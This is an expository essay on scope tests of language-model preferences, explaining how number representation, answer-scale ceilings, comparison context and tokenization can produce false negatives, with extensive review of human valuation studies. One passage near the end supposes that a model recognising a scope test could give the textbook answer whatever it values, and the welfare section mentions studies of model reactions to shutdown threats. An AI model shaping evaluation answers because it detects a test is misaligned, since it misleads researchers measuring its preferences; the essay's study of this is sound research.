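# Number understanding and false negatives in scope tests of AI values

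## Scope tests and the steps between a number and an answer

A scope test checks whether the value someone places on a good, or on avoiding a harm, changes with its amount. The tester asks the same question about two or more quantities, keeps everything else the same, and compares the answers. Economists developed the method for surveys about things without a market price, such as clean rivers. People often fail it. In one famous survey, respondents offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) states the minimum requirement for passing, which is that a respondent must value a larger good at least as highly as a smaller one it contains. The paper applies this requirement to six language models, the AI systems that produce the text in products such as ChatGPT.

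Suppose that a language model tells its users it dislikes alphabetising long lists. Such an aversion is plausible. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they had chosen, and found that the models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, as alphabetising is. A tester has the model collect points in a game, then asks how many it would give up to spare other copies of itself 100 such jobs. In a fresh conversation, the tester asks the same question about 1,000,000 jobs. If the model offers 20 points both times, it fails the scope test.

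The scope slope puts a number on the result. It is the slope of the logarithm of the valuation against the logarithm of the quantity, which for two questions comes to

slope = log(second answer ÷ first answer) ÷ log(second quantity ÷ first quantity).

A slope of 1 means the answer grows in proportion to the stake, and a slope of 0 means it does not grow. A respondent can sincerely believe that the millionth job matters less than the first, so a slope below 1 is not necessarily a failure. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which slopes count as failing. In the examples below, any slope under 0.1 fails.

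A model can fail a scope test because it does not care more about a million jobs than about a hundred, or because it has not taken in, while answering, how much larger a million is. If it does value the larger stake more, the failure is a false negative. Alexander and Kling acknowledge the same ambiguity in people, remarking that a person who fails "may simply have cognitive limits". They avoid the problem by casting the model as an adviser to a household, since an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake whatever the cause. This does not help when the question is what the model itself values, because indifference and incomprehension then lead to opposite conclusions.

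Researchers on AI welfare, who ask whether AI systems have interests that people ought to weigh, are most exposed to this problem. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, focus on preferences because many theories link getting what one prefers with faring well. Companies have begun to act on such measurements. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to question each of its models about its retirement before withdrawing it, and some of its Claude models can end a distressing conversation. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, points out that both policies depend on measuring what a model prefers.

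A statement of aversion is, on its own, weak evidence for a preference. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often complain about tedious work, so a model could produce the complaint without having the preference. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method from animal research. An animal that tolerates more extreme temperatures for better food gives some evidence of how much each matters to it. Keeling and colleagues offered models points in a game, attached a stipulated pain to the highest-scoring option, and raised the intensity of the pain to see whether the models would give up points. A scope test instead varies the number of instances.

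Passing a scope test would not prove that a model feels anything. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that current experiments fail to separate pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments and role-play, and Alexander and Kling concede that a model could pass their tests with a well-learned rule of thumb. Researchers also disagree about how much models' statements reveal about their inner states. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) treats models' expressions of pleasure and pain as signs of an increasingly coherent property, whereas *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models do not work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. A flat result on a scope test seems to be strong evidence for the sceptics, because a model that minds each job should mind a million jobs much more than a hundred. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model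 gets from the number in the question to the number in its answer.

### The chain from numeral to answer

The question contains a numeral, which is a written form: 1,000,000, or "one million". The numeral stands for a magnitude, the size itself. While answering, the model takes the numeral to stand for some size, and this represented magnitude may or may not match the true one. The model places a value on sparing that many jobs. Then it has to turn the value into an answer of whatever kind the question demands, perhaps a number of points, a rating from 0 to 100 or a vote. In short:

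numeral → represented magnitude → value → answer

A language model doesn't have to work through these steps separately. Separating them is a way to sort the possible causes of a flat result, and it becomes useful once each step has its own slope.

The simplest assumption is that each step is a power function, which raises its input to a fixed exponent and multiplies by a constant. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed this form in 1957 for the relation between a physical stimulus and the strength of the sensation. On logarithmic axes a power function is a straight line with the exponent as its slope, as RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* explains, and an exponent below 1 makes the function compressive. With an exponent of 0.5, for instance, a hundredfold increase in the input yields only a tenfold increase in the output. Write *p*, *q* and *r* for the exponents of the three steps, and *a*, *b*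 and *c* for the constants:

represented magnitude = *a* × quantity^*p*

value = *b* × represented magnitude^*q*

answer = *c* × value^*r*

Substituting each line into the next and taking logarithms gives

log(answer) = constant + (*p* × *q* × *r*) × log(quantity).

The scope slope is therefore the product of the three slopes. The constants affect how high the answers are but not how fast they grow. If the steps are smooth curves of some other shape, the product rule still holds at each quantity, with the local slope of each curve in place of the exponent. If any of the three slopes is zero, the scope slope is also zero.

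Now take two models that play the points game. Both turn value into points faithfully, so *r* is 1 for each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from quantity to represented magnitude (*p*) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Slope from represented magnitude to value (*q*) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Size that the model takes "100" to stand for | 100 | 100 |
| Size that the model takes "1,000,000" to stand for | 1,000,000 | about 158 |
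| Points offered to spare 100 jobs | 20 | 20 |
| Points offered to spare 1,000,000 jobs | about 32 | about 32 |

The quantity rises by a factor of 10,000, and 10,000 to the power 0.05 is about 1.58, so both models raise their offer from 20 points to about 32. Both have a scope slope of 0.05 and fail the test. Model A represents the number of jobs accurately but gives little weight to the difference. Model B gives every job equal weight but answers as though the larger number were about 158. Model B's failure is a false negative, because it would offer 200,000 points if it represented the larger number accurately. More questions in the same format would not distinguish the models, because they would give the same answer at every quantity.

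A third model could give practically the same answers without any single step accounting for them. If each of its three slopes were 0.37, an unremarkable degree of compression, their product would be 0.05.

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *A test of a two-stage model of magnitude judgment* (1968), Curtis, Attneave and Harrington had ten students lift weights of 10 to 310 grams and give a number for how heavy each felt. The numbers grew roughly as the weight to the power 0.746. Felt heaviness might grow that slowly, or the students might not have used numbers in proportion to what they felt. These judgments alone could not distinguish the two explanations, because they depend only on the product of a sensory exponent, which relates weight to felt heaviness, and a numerical exponent, which relates felt heaviness to the number given. Curtis and colleagues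 therefore also asked for the difference between two weights. In that task the sensory exponent applies to each weight before the subtraction and the numerical exponent applies to the result, so the two can be estimated separately. The estimates were 0.645 for the sensory exponent and 1.141 for the numerical exponent. Their product is 0.736, close to the 0.746 from the first task.

Two of the students roughly resemble Models A and B. Their overall exponents were similar, at 0.90 and 0.97, but their estimated sensory exponents were 0.48 and 0.76. The first student offset the lower sensory exponent by spreading the numbers out more. The study had only ten people lifting weights, and their judgments of light weights departed from a pure power function, so Curtis and colleagues had to add a constant. The design is still useful for scope tests, because separating two steps requires a second task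 that combines them differently.

### An answer scale already near its top

The last step, giving an answer on the tester's scale, provides a third explanation for a flat result. Suppose the tester asks for a rating of how bad the treatment is, from 0 to 100, and the model answers 95 for 100 jobs. Its answer for a million jobs can be at most 100. Whatever its number understanding or values, its scope slope cannot exceed log(100 ÷ 95) ÷ log(10,000), which is less than 0.006. Even a respondent who answers 1 for 100 jobs and 100 for a million has a slope of only 0.5. A proportional answer would have to be 10,000 times larger for the million jobs, which is impossible with whole numbers from 1 to 100.

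In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each amount was in its own conversation, the fitted exponents for nine models ran from 0.01 to 0.37. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings for gains of £2 or less averaged 76 per cent of the maximum, and it gave gains of £6 or more the maximum rating. When two of the models were given all the amounts in a single prompt, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so a fixed inability to read the amounts is unlikely to have caused their flat ratings. It is still uncertain whether a model given one amount alone misjudges its size or only cannot tell where it belongs on the scale. Marks and Vollberg suggest testing scales without an upper limit next.

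Votes also have a ceiling, because once every vote is yes, a larger improvement in the water cannot attract more. Alexander and Kling asked models to vote on clean-water policies at annual taxes of up to $3,000, and Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round. When they asked it outright for the highest acceptable tax, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650, so the votes do not show that it valued every policy at more than $3,000. They suspect that a tendency to answer "yes" may flatten such curves.

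So the answer step deserves as much suspicion as the other two. Hung, for example, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and repetitive work, in five question formats. Five models gave enough usable answers to compare, and among these, 87.6 per cent of the variance between models depended on the question format.

### Encoded, reportable, used

Saying that a model "knows" how large a number is can mean several things, and telling them apart requires a rough understanding of how a language model works.

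A model receives text as a series of tokens. A token may be a word or part of a word, and in a number it is often one to three digits. A long numeral can therefore reach the model in several parts, which the model has to combine.

For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state at that point, and revises the list through a series of layers. Mistral-7B, a small model that researchers often study, has 32 layers. The state after the last layer determines which token the model is likely to produce next. Anything the model has computed about a numeral by a given layer must be somewhere in these lists.

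A probe is a simple statistical model, often just a linear regression, that a researcher trains to read some property from the internal states. The researcher feeds in numerals of known size, fits the probe to the resulting states, and checks its predictions on numerals that were not used to fit it. The technique came from linguistics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its rise to studies that tested whether a layer's states contain information such as a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length.

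We can distinguish three grades of representation. A magnitude is *encoded* if someone can read it from the model's internal states, *reportable* if the model can state it or compare it with another when asked, and *used* if it affects the answer under study.

A model can encode the size of a number and still often fail to report it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed small models with seven to eight billion parameters and recovered the sizes of numbers in artificial test sentences with a median error of about 2.3 per cent. But when they asked the models which of two numbers was larger, with one in scientific notation and the other not, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580, the models were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no errors, so a model asked directly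 whether 1,000,000 exceeds 100 will say that it does.

*Encoded* is the weakest grade, and it means very little unless the probe is restricted in some way. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves, under a mild assumption, that a model's internal representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. The same reasoning applies to a number's size, which its digits already determine. A probe's success is informative only if the probe is simple, because the information must then be in a form that later layers could easily use. Those layers may still not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on states that have no causal connection to the output, and Yuchi and colleagues list this first among the limitations of their own work.

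The grade that matters for a scope test is *used*, and it always applies to a particular answer. For example, in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* the models consistently chose saving more lives over saving fewer, but they wrote no better essays when told that a winning essay would save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake. A model can also react to the subject of a question and ignore the amount. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson et al., 2025) guarded against this in its experiments on threats such as shutdown and deletion by including versions with the stake set to zero, to test whether models detected the threat itself or only responded to alarming words. A model that responds only to the word "deletion" will produce a flat slope, even if it could correctly state the number of deletions when asked.

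To establish that a model uses a magnitude, an experimenter has to change it, either in the prompt or directly in the internal state, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the model used the magnitude. If it does not, the model may have ignored the magnitude, or may have fully considered it and given it no weight. A scope test alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so the experimenter needs a second question with the same numerals.

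### Compression and noise

Yuchi and colleagues found that the models' internal states vary roughly linearly with the logarithm of a number. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the code for 100 is 2 and the code for 1,000,000 is 6. Each code belongs to exactly one size, which can be recovered by raising 10 to the power of the code. Engineers multiplied for centuries with slide rules, which also store numbers as logarithms. So although 6 is only three times 2, it doesn't follow that the model treats a million as three times a hundred or that it must fail every scope test.

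The scope slope depends on how later steps in the model use the code. If a later step treats 2 and 6 as the sizes, the answer will be three times as large for the larger stake, which gives a scope slope of about 0.12. If a later step undoes the logarithm, the slope will be 1. The represented magnitude in the chain is the size that the model acts on, so in the second case it is a million, however compact the code. The weightlifters show a mild version of the second case, since their average sensory exponent was below 1 and their average use of numbers brought it part of the way back toward 1.

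Noise is different, because it destroys information. Suppose the code for a number is its base-10 logarithm plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The codes for 100 and 1,000,000 are then 40 standard deviations apart, and the model will never mix them up. But the codes for 100 and 120 are only about 0.8 standard deviations apart, so a model comparing them would put the numbers in the right order about 71 per cent of the time. No later step can improve on that, because the same code could have come from either number. The standard deviation would have to be around 5, fifty times as large, for the model to confuse 100 and 1,000,000 about as often.

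When Yuchi and colleagues compared pairs of numbers using the sizes their probes read from the models, accuracy declined once the two numbers were within a factor of two, and fell to chance when they differed by less than about 15 per cent. Part of that error came from the probes. A separate probe, trained to identify the larger number from the model's state after it had read both, did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven models. The error in a probe's reading is therefore only an upper limit on the model's own error.

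Noise flattens a scope slope when the system compensates for an unreliable signal by shifting its estimate towards the size that is usual in that context. If the noise only scattered the represented magnitudes around the right logarithm, the answers would scatter too, and a tester could recover the slope by averaging the logarithms of many answers. When the system does compensate, the best estimate of the logarithm is a weighted average of the signal and the usual value. The signal's weight is *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *σ*²), where *s* is the spread of the sizes that the system expects, in logarithms, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. This weight is the slope *p* of the first step. If the noise is as large as the expected spread, *p* is one half, and a ratio of 10,000 between two stakes shrinks to a ratio of 100. If the noise is far larger than the spread, *p* approaches zero. All big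 numerals then mean roughly "a great many" to the system, and its answers stay level even if it cares about each job.

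## Numeracy and scope insensitivity in people

People give flat answers too, and economists and psychologists have argued about why for more than thirty years. The argument grew out of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Exxon expected claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Nobody buys or sells such wildlife, so economists would have to ask people what it was worth to them. Exxon paid the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to test whether such answers are accurate.

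*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area. Each shopper filled in a booklet about migrating waterfowl that die after landing in waste-oil ponds. The government could make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and oil companies would pass on the cost. Shoppers were asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, to prevent the deaths. Each shopper saw only one figure for yearly deaths, chosen at random from 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000.

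Desvousges and colleagues had 855 usable answers. The mean payment was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups. From 2,000 to 200,000 birds, the scope slope of the means is 0.02. A slope of 1 was unlikely because few households could pay a hundred times $80 every year, but tight budgets do not explain why the mean barely changed. Chance does not explain much either. Individual payments varied widely, with standard deviations of $132 to $187, so the $8 difference has a margin of error of about $29 either way. Even at the top of that range, the slope would be only about 0.08.

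The shoppers' booklet also gave each number as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the region, described as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". Desvousges and colleagues included the shares because people in earlier focus groups had often worked out percentages for themselves. The shares were only a rough help, because the first two labels sound almost alike even though the numbers they describe differ tenfold.

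While developing the questionnaires, the team also found reasons for flat answers that were unrelated to reading numerals. Many people were estimating what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Some worried that children might fall into the ponds. The team reworded the booklet to address both problems, but acknowledged that the study did not determine why the payments stayed flat.

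### How economists replied

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objected that this was a quick survey of mostly young shoppers, in which a few very large answers distorted the averages. Using trimmed averages, which exclude the extreme answers, he found that payments rose with the percentage of birds saved. His fitted line runs from about $48 for the smallest number of birds to about $64 for the largest. But the trimmed averages did not rise at every step, and Carson conceded that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

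Carson found more evidence of an effect in a repeat of the survey. Two other researchers working for Exxon, Schkade and Payne, had given the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered, and had reported no significant effect. Carson pointed out that their analysis ignored the order of the three quantities. When he tested for a steady rise, he found one, with medians of $25, $30 and $50. In a third Exxon study, people offered an average of $29 to protect one wilderness area with about a tenth of the total acreage, and $79 to protect all 57 areas.

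Converting these results into scope slopes makes them easier to compare.

| Comparison | Quantity rises by a factor of | Payment rises by a factor of | Scope slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird survey, means (Desvousges and colleagues) | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Bird survey, extreme answers trimmed (Carson) | 100 | 1.35 | 0.07 |
| Bird questionnaire answered aloud, medians | 100 | 2 | 0.15 |
| One wilderness area against all 57, means | about 10 | 2.8 | 0.44 |

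Much of the dispute is about how steep these slopes have to be. Carson stresses that economic theory does not determine how much more people should pay for a larger good, so a survey can pass a scope test if people pay twice as much for a good that is a hundred times larger. In 1993 a panel advising the US government listed "inadequate responsiveness" to scope among the faults that make a survey unreliable, and economists have disagreed ever since about what is adequate. Desvousges and two co-authors proposed criteria in 2012, as Hanemann, Kanninen and colleagues recount in *On the adequacy of scope test results*. Desvousges's team found that nearly all past surveys lacked the data needed to apply the criteria, and concluded that one survey with the data failed them. Hanemann's group had run that survey and disputed the conclusion.

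Carson counts more than 30 scope tests on separate samples, and argues that good design and pretesting can generally prevent insensitivity. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001) likewise conclude in *Contingent Valuation* that careful work resolves many of the alleged problems with such surveys. In most of the faults Carson lists, people read the number correctly but then answer about some other quantity. They may doubt that a large programme will deliver what it promises, or treat a vaguely described good as a symbol of something bigger. Told that buying a habitat will protect two of its five endangered species, they may conclude that it will protect all five, and pay accordingly.

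### Misplacing a million

Some people misjudge the sizes of large numbers. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked American adults to mark numbers on a line from one thousand to one billion. One million belongs a thousandth of the way along, or a millimetre from the left end of a metre-long line. About half of the participants spaced the numbers correctly, and nearly all the others put one million close to the middle.

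These participants spaced numbers evenly within each half of the line, which puts ten million just past the middle. A logarithmic scale would also put a million at the middle, because a thousand, a million and a billion have three, six and nine zeros, but it would put ten million two-thirds of the way along. Landy and colleagues concluded that the participants were treating "thousand", "million" and "billion" as equal steps in a count. Language models, by contrast, represent numbers internally on a roughly logarithmic scale.

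Someone who acted on those positions would treat a billion as twice a million. A ratio of 1,000 would shrink to 2, so the slope from quantity to represented magnitude would be 0.1, and a person who cared equally about every life would look almost indifferent to scale. People may not act on the magnitudes they mark on a line. But the participants who misplaced the million also took a more favorable view of political measures that would achieve very little, so the error does seem to affect other judgments.

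This error cannot explain the bird survey, because 2,000 and 200,000 are both in the thousands. Even the participants who made the error spaced numbers evenly within that range, so they would have placed 200,000 far beyond 2,000. The error should matter most when two stakes fall under different number words, such as a thousand jobs and a million jobs.

### Numerate donors

If poor number understanding causes flat answers, people who are good with numbers should give fewer of them. Psychologists measure numeracy with short tests. A typical question is how many people out of 10,000 will catch a virus if the chance of catching it is 0.0005.

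In *Numeracy as a precursor to pro-social behavior*, Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2011) gave a 15-question test of this kind to 168 people who had imagined donating to starving children. Some had read that their gift would help one child out of a group of 100, and others that it would help five. Some had also seen photographs of the children.

The more numerate participants did not respond more strongly to the number of children. Neither the number of children nor numeracy had a significant effect on donations, and there was no sign of an interaction between them. People who saw photographs offered somewhat more for one child than for five, while people who saw none offered somewhat more for five, but this pattern fell just short of statistical significance. When Dickert and colleagues split the sample by numeracy, only the less numerate half showed the pattern clearly, so photographs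 perhaps had less influence on numerate people.

Everybody knows that five is more than one, so misread numbers can't explain the flat answers in this study. Using such small numbers also makes the study a poor test of how numeracy affects responses to large ones. The study also used hypothetical gifts and a numeracy test mostly about chances and frequencies. An experiment that compared thousands of victims with millions might well give different results.

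Numeracy did affect how people responded to notation. In an earlier experiment with 174 people, Dickert and colleagues described the child who would receive the gift as either "one out of 100" or "one percent out of 100". Less numerate people offered more when they read "one out of 100", while the wording made no difference to the more numerate. This result appeared only when the researchers split people into two groups at the median score, so it needs repeating. The more numerate also offered less overall, and Dickert and colleagues suspect this was because they noticed how small a share of the children they would be helping. In the study with one or five children, numerate people's gifts correlated at 0.59 with their estimates of how much good the gift would do, and had almost no relation to how vividly they could picture the child.

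So skill with numbers may lead people to attend to a different number from the one the tester varied. Kleber, Dickert and colleagues point out in *Same numbers, different meanings* (2013) that a request for donations contains three numbers: how many people the gift could help, how many are in need, and the first as a proportion of the second.

### Saving lives and saving shares

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) kept the number of lives saved constant and changed how many people were at risk. They asked 162 students to rate the benefit of sending a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. The students rated the benefit at 6.5 out of 8 when the camp held 11,000 people, and at 4.5 when it held 250,000. They chose to send the plane to small camps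 93 per cent of the time and to large camps 59 per cent of the time.

The researchers call this *psychophysical numbing*. Just as a candle adds less apparent brightness to a bright room than to a dark one, saving a fixed number of people seems to matter less when many others remain in danger. Slovic (2024) describes the incoherence in *Valuing life*: people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk, but the same life loses its value to them when it is one of many in a larger tragedy.

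On a check question, 17 per cent of the students wrongly thought that the plane would save substantially more people in the small camps. The effect remained after Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. In a smaller study with 54 students, most recognised that two aid programmes would save the same 4,500 lives, but 44 per cent still said that it was better to save them in the smaller camp. These students could report the number but gave it less weight than the tester expected, which reflects their values, or at least the values they were ready to defend.

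Another 22 students in the smaller study said, when asked directly, that neither camp was better. Yet when they had compared each programme with an unrelated one, about roads or jobs, they had favoured the small camp more strongly. The group is small and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). If the difference is real, the students' indirect answers misrepresented their stated value, even though they had not misread any number. A scope test of an AI can produce a false negative in the same way.

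Shares complicate ordinary scope tests too. In the bird survey, the number of birds saved rose together with the share of the population saved, so a person who cared only about shares would have seen a change from almost nothing to about 2 per cent. Fixing the total population does not separate number from share, and if the survey leaves the total out, people may assume one.

### A number with nothing beside it

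The psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed an explanation for flat answers that requires neither poor number skills nor indifference. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), he asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one ($24 against $20), but people who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19).

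Hsee's explanation is that a torn cover is obviously bad, whereas 10,000 entries means little to someone who does not know how many a music dictionary usually has. Buyers can use the number once they have a second dictionary for comparison. A buyer who sees only one dictionary can read 10,000 and could say that it is half of 20,000, but does not know how to judge the dictionary's value from it. Such a buyer does care about the number of entries, so a valuation that does not change with it is a false negative, and checking whether the buyer understands the numerals would not catch the error.

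The bird survey fits this account. Few shoppers could have known whether 20,000 is a lot of waterfowl to lose in a year. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists who ran the survey, writes in a foreword to the 2010 edition that people in markets see the alternatives they are choosing among, and that the survey set a stricter standard by showing respondents only one level of harm. Language models may also need to compare amounts. Marks and Vollberg tested two models with all the amounts in one prompt, and both gave much steeper ratings.

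Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that the same 165 students judged treatments differently when they considered them separately and side by side. On separate pages, the students read about three diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year, and stated how many lives a treatment would have to save to justify $10 million. About 65 per cent required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases. Among them, the median requirement rose from 9,000 to 100,000. The students then saw the three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save. A majority ranked them by that number, and only about 16 per cent ranked them by the share of victims saved. Because the second task also told students how many lives each treatment would save, the side-by-side comparison may not fully explain the change.

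A change of unit can also help. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an experiment by Summers and others in which people judged the size of wars by their death tolls. The judgments grew in proportion to the toll raised to the power 0.32, so a hundredfold increase in deaths made a war seem a little over four times as great. When the same losses were given as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional. Respondents who could not represent large death tolls at all would be unlikely to recover so completely. The smaller daily figures may have been easier to grasp, or they may have suited the scale better, but we can't tell which from the exponents alone.

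More data does not always help. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) showed people videos about a humanitarian crisis and let them donate money. Photographs and stories of individuals drew the largest donations, and a mixture of stories and charts drew the smallest. The study measured how much people gave, but not whether they gave more when the crisis was larger, so it provides little evidence about scope slopes. Its result is still a reason not to use the size of a donation to judge whether someone has understood the scale of a crisis.

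Help with numbers therefore seems to restore scope sensitivity when it gives people something to compare the number with, or a unit they can work in. The rough percentages in the bird survey did neither very well. A direct test would be to teach numeracy to a random half of a group and then give everyone a scope test with large numbers, but most research linking numeracy to decisions is only correlational.

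In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that economists had overlooked scope insensitivity because they asked the same person about several quantities. Someone who has just offered $80 to save 2,000 birds can see that the same offer for 200,000 looks foolish, and may raise it to be consistent. Carson thinks such tests are more informative than Kahneman allows. Even so, offers that rise steeply with quantity in a side-by-side test are better evidence that people can use the number than that they care about the things being counted.

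### From shoppers to language models

A shopper who read a second booklet would remember the first, so the bird survey compared different people and could only measure how the average changed from group to group. A tester can ask a language model about each quantity in a fresh conversation, where it has no memory of the others, and so get a complete slope for one respondent without letting it compare quantities.

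The tester can also repeat each question thousands of times. If a model's answers were as scattered as the shoppers', 10,000 answers per quantity would cut the margin of error on the bird survey's $8 difference from $29 to about $5. But repetition doesn't correct for a misleading question or a numeral that the model misreads every time.

Several of the human explanations do not easily apply to models. A model has no household budget, and nobody knows whether it forms anything like the mental picture of a starving child that moved Dickert's less numerate donors. Numeracy tests are also less informative for models. In people, a good score on questions about percentages suggests a general ease with numbers, but a model can do advanced mathematics and still make mistakes with two numerals in different notations, as Yuchi and colleagues found.

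The difficulty of judging a number on its own does carry over to models. A model that sees only the figure of 1,000,000 alphabetising jobs has no obvious way to tell whether that is a heavy load for copies of itself, or whether 20 points is a generous offer. It may also doubt that the million jobs exist, much as survey respondents doubt large programmes, and answer about a smaller number that it finds believable. Unlike the shoppers in Atlanta, it has probably read about the bird survey. A model that recognises a scope test could raise its offer because it knows the textbook answer, and its offers would then rise steeply with the number of jobs whatever it values.

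## How tokenization and training text affect the way models read numbers

Before a model receives a question about 1,000,000 alphabetising jobs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with an entry from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has an entry for "100", that entry doesn't show that the token consists of a 1 and two 0s. The model has to learn the value of each token from its training text, and the same token can have very different values in different numerals.

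Early tokenizers treated digits like any other text. They used byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that the results were haphazard in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For example, 710 could have its own token while 711 had none, so two numerals of the same length could be split in different places.

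Most later tokenizers follow a fixed rule for digits. The table shows where three common rules put the cuts.

| Numeral | Groups of three from the left | Groups of three from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 · 0 · 0 |
| 1000 | 100 · 0 | 1 · 000 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 |
| 100000 | 100 · 000 | 100 · 000 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 |
| 1000000 | 100 · 000 · 0 | 1 · 000 · 000 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 |
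| 1234567 | 123 · 456 · 7 | 1 · 234 · 567 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 |

A left-to-right tokenizer that groups digits in threes splits 1234567 into "123", "456" and "7", so no token corresponds to the millions (1) or the thousands (234). The token "123" is worth 1,230,000 in this number, 123,000 in 123456 and 12,300 in 12345. The model can't determine which value applies until it has processed the rest of the number.

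Splitting a number into tokens from the right gives the groups that people mark with commas, so the last group always counts ones and the group before it thousands. As *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) points out, the boundaries also stay in the same place when a sum carries over into a new digit. Giving each digit its own token avoids the grouping problem, but a million then takes seven tokens, and the model has to keep track of how many zeros it has read.

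Left-to-right cutting is awkward for scope tests because testers tend to use powers of ten. Every power of ten from 100 upwards starts with the token "100", and only the zeros after it differ. For example, 1000000 has the same tokens as 100000 plus a final "0", so a model that missed that token would be wrong by a factor of ten.

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, ran into the problem when they built a calculator into Llama 3.1, a Meta model that groups digits from the left. The calculator had to work out each digit's position from the model's internal states. This caused serious trouble when they numbered the positions from the right, as place value does. Numbering them from the left solved this.

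### The comma experiment

Testers can change how a number is split into tokens, without changing the model, by adding commas. OpenAI's tokenizers have no entries that combine digits with commas, so each comma becomes its own token and the digits between commas fall into right-to-left groups. Singh and Strouse used this to test the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, showing the model eight solved examples before each problem. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

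Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same positions, which suggests that commas didn't help just because people normally write large numbers that way. Singh and Strouse also tested whether the extra tokens helped, since they might give the model more steps in which to compute. They put separators at the left-to-right boundaries, as in 830#208#0, and added spaces around the plus sign. Neither change raised accuracy to the level reached with commas.

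Most of the errors came from problems whose answer had more digits than either of the numbers being added, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The first tokens of the two numbers, 830 and 352, represent tens of thousands, while the first token of the answer, 118, represents hundreds of thousands. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 per cent of these problems right when the numbers were written without commas. Its wrong answers nearly always had the right length and the right first three digits but a wrong fourth digit, which put them within 1 per cent of the correct answer. Errors this small matter little in a scope test, which depends on the size of a number.

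GPT-3.5 could also fix the problem itself. When the solved examples led it to rewrite the numbers with commas before adding, it did nearly as well as when it was given them with commas. It could convert between the two ways of splitting the digits when it wrote out the conversion, but did not do so otherwise. The way the digits were split had much less effect on GPT-4's June 2023 version, but the effect grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model.

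### Tokenizers in current models

Companies split numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models use a token for each digit, while OpenAI's recent open models and newer Llama models have a token for every number of one to three digits. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also use single-digit tokens, according to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025). DeepSeek has changed its method. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes single-digit tokens in DeepSeek-V2, but the later DeepSeek-R1 has multi-digit ones.

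Claude 2.1 still used plain byte pair encoding for numbers in 2023. Anthropic does not publish its newer tokenizers, but *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes a reverse-engineered version that splits numbers into groups of one to three digits, as OpenAI's GPT-4o does. GPT-4o forms these groups from the left, while *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that forms them from the right, turning 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. The report cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for this choice.

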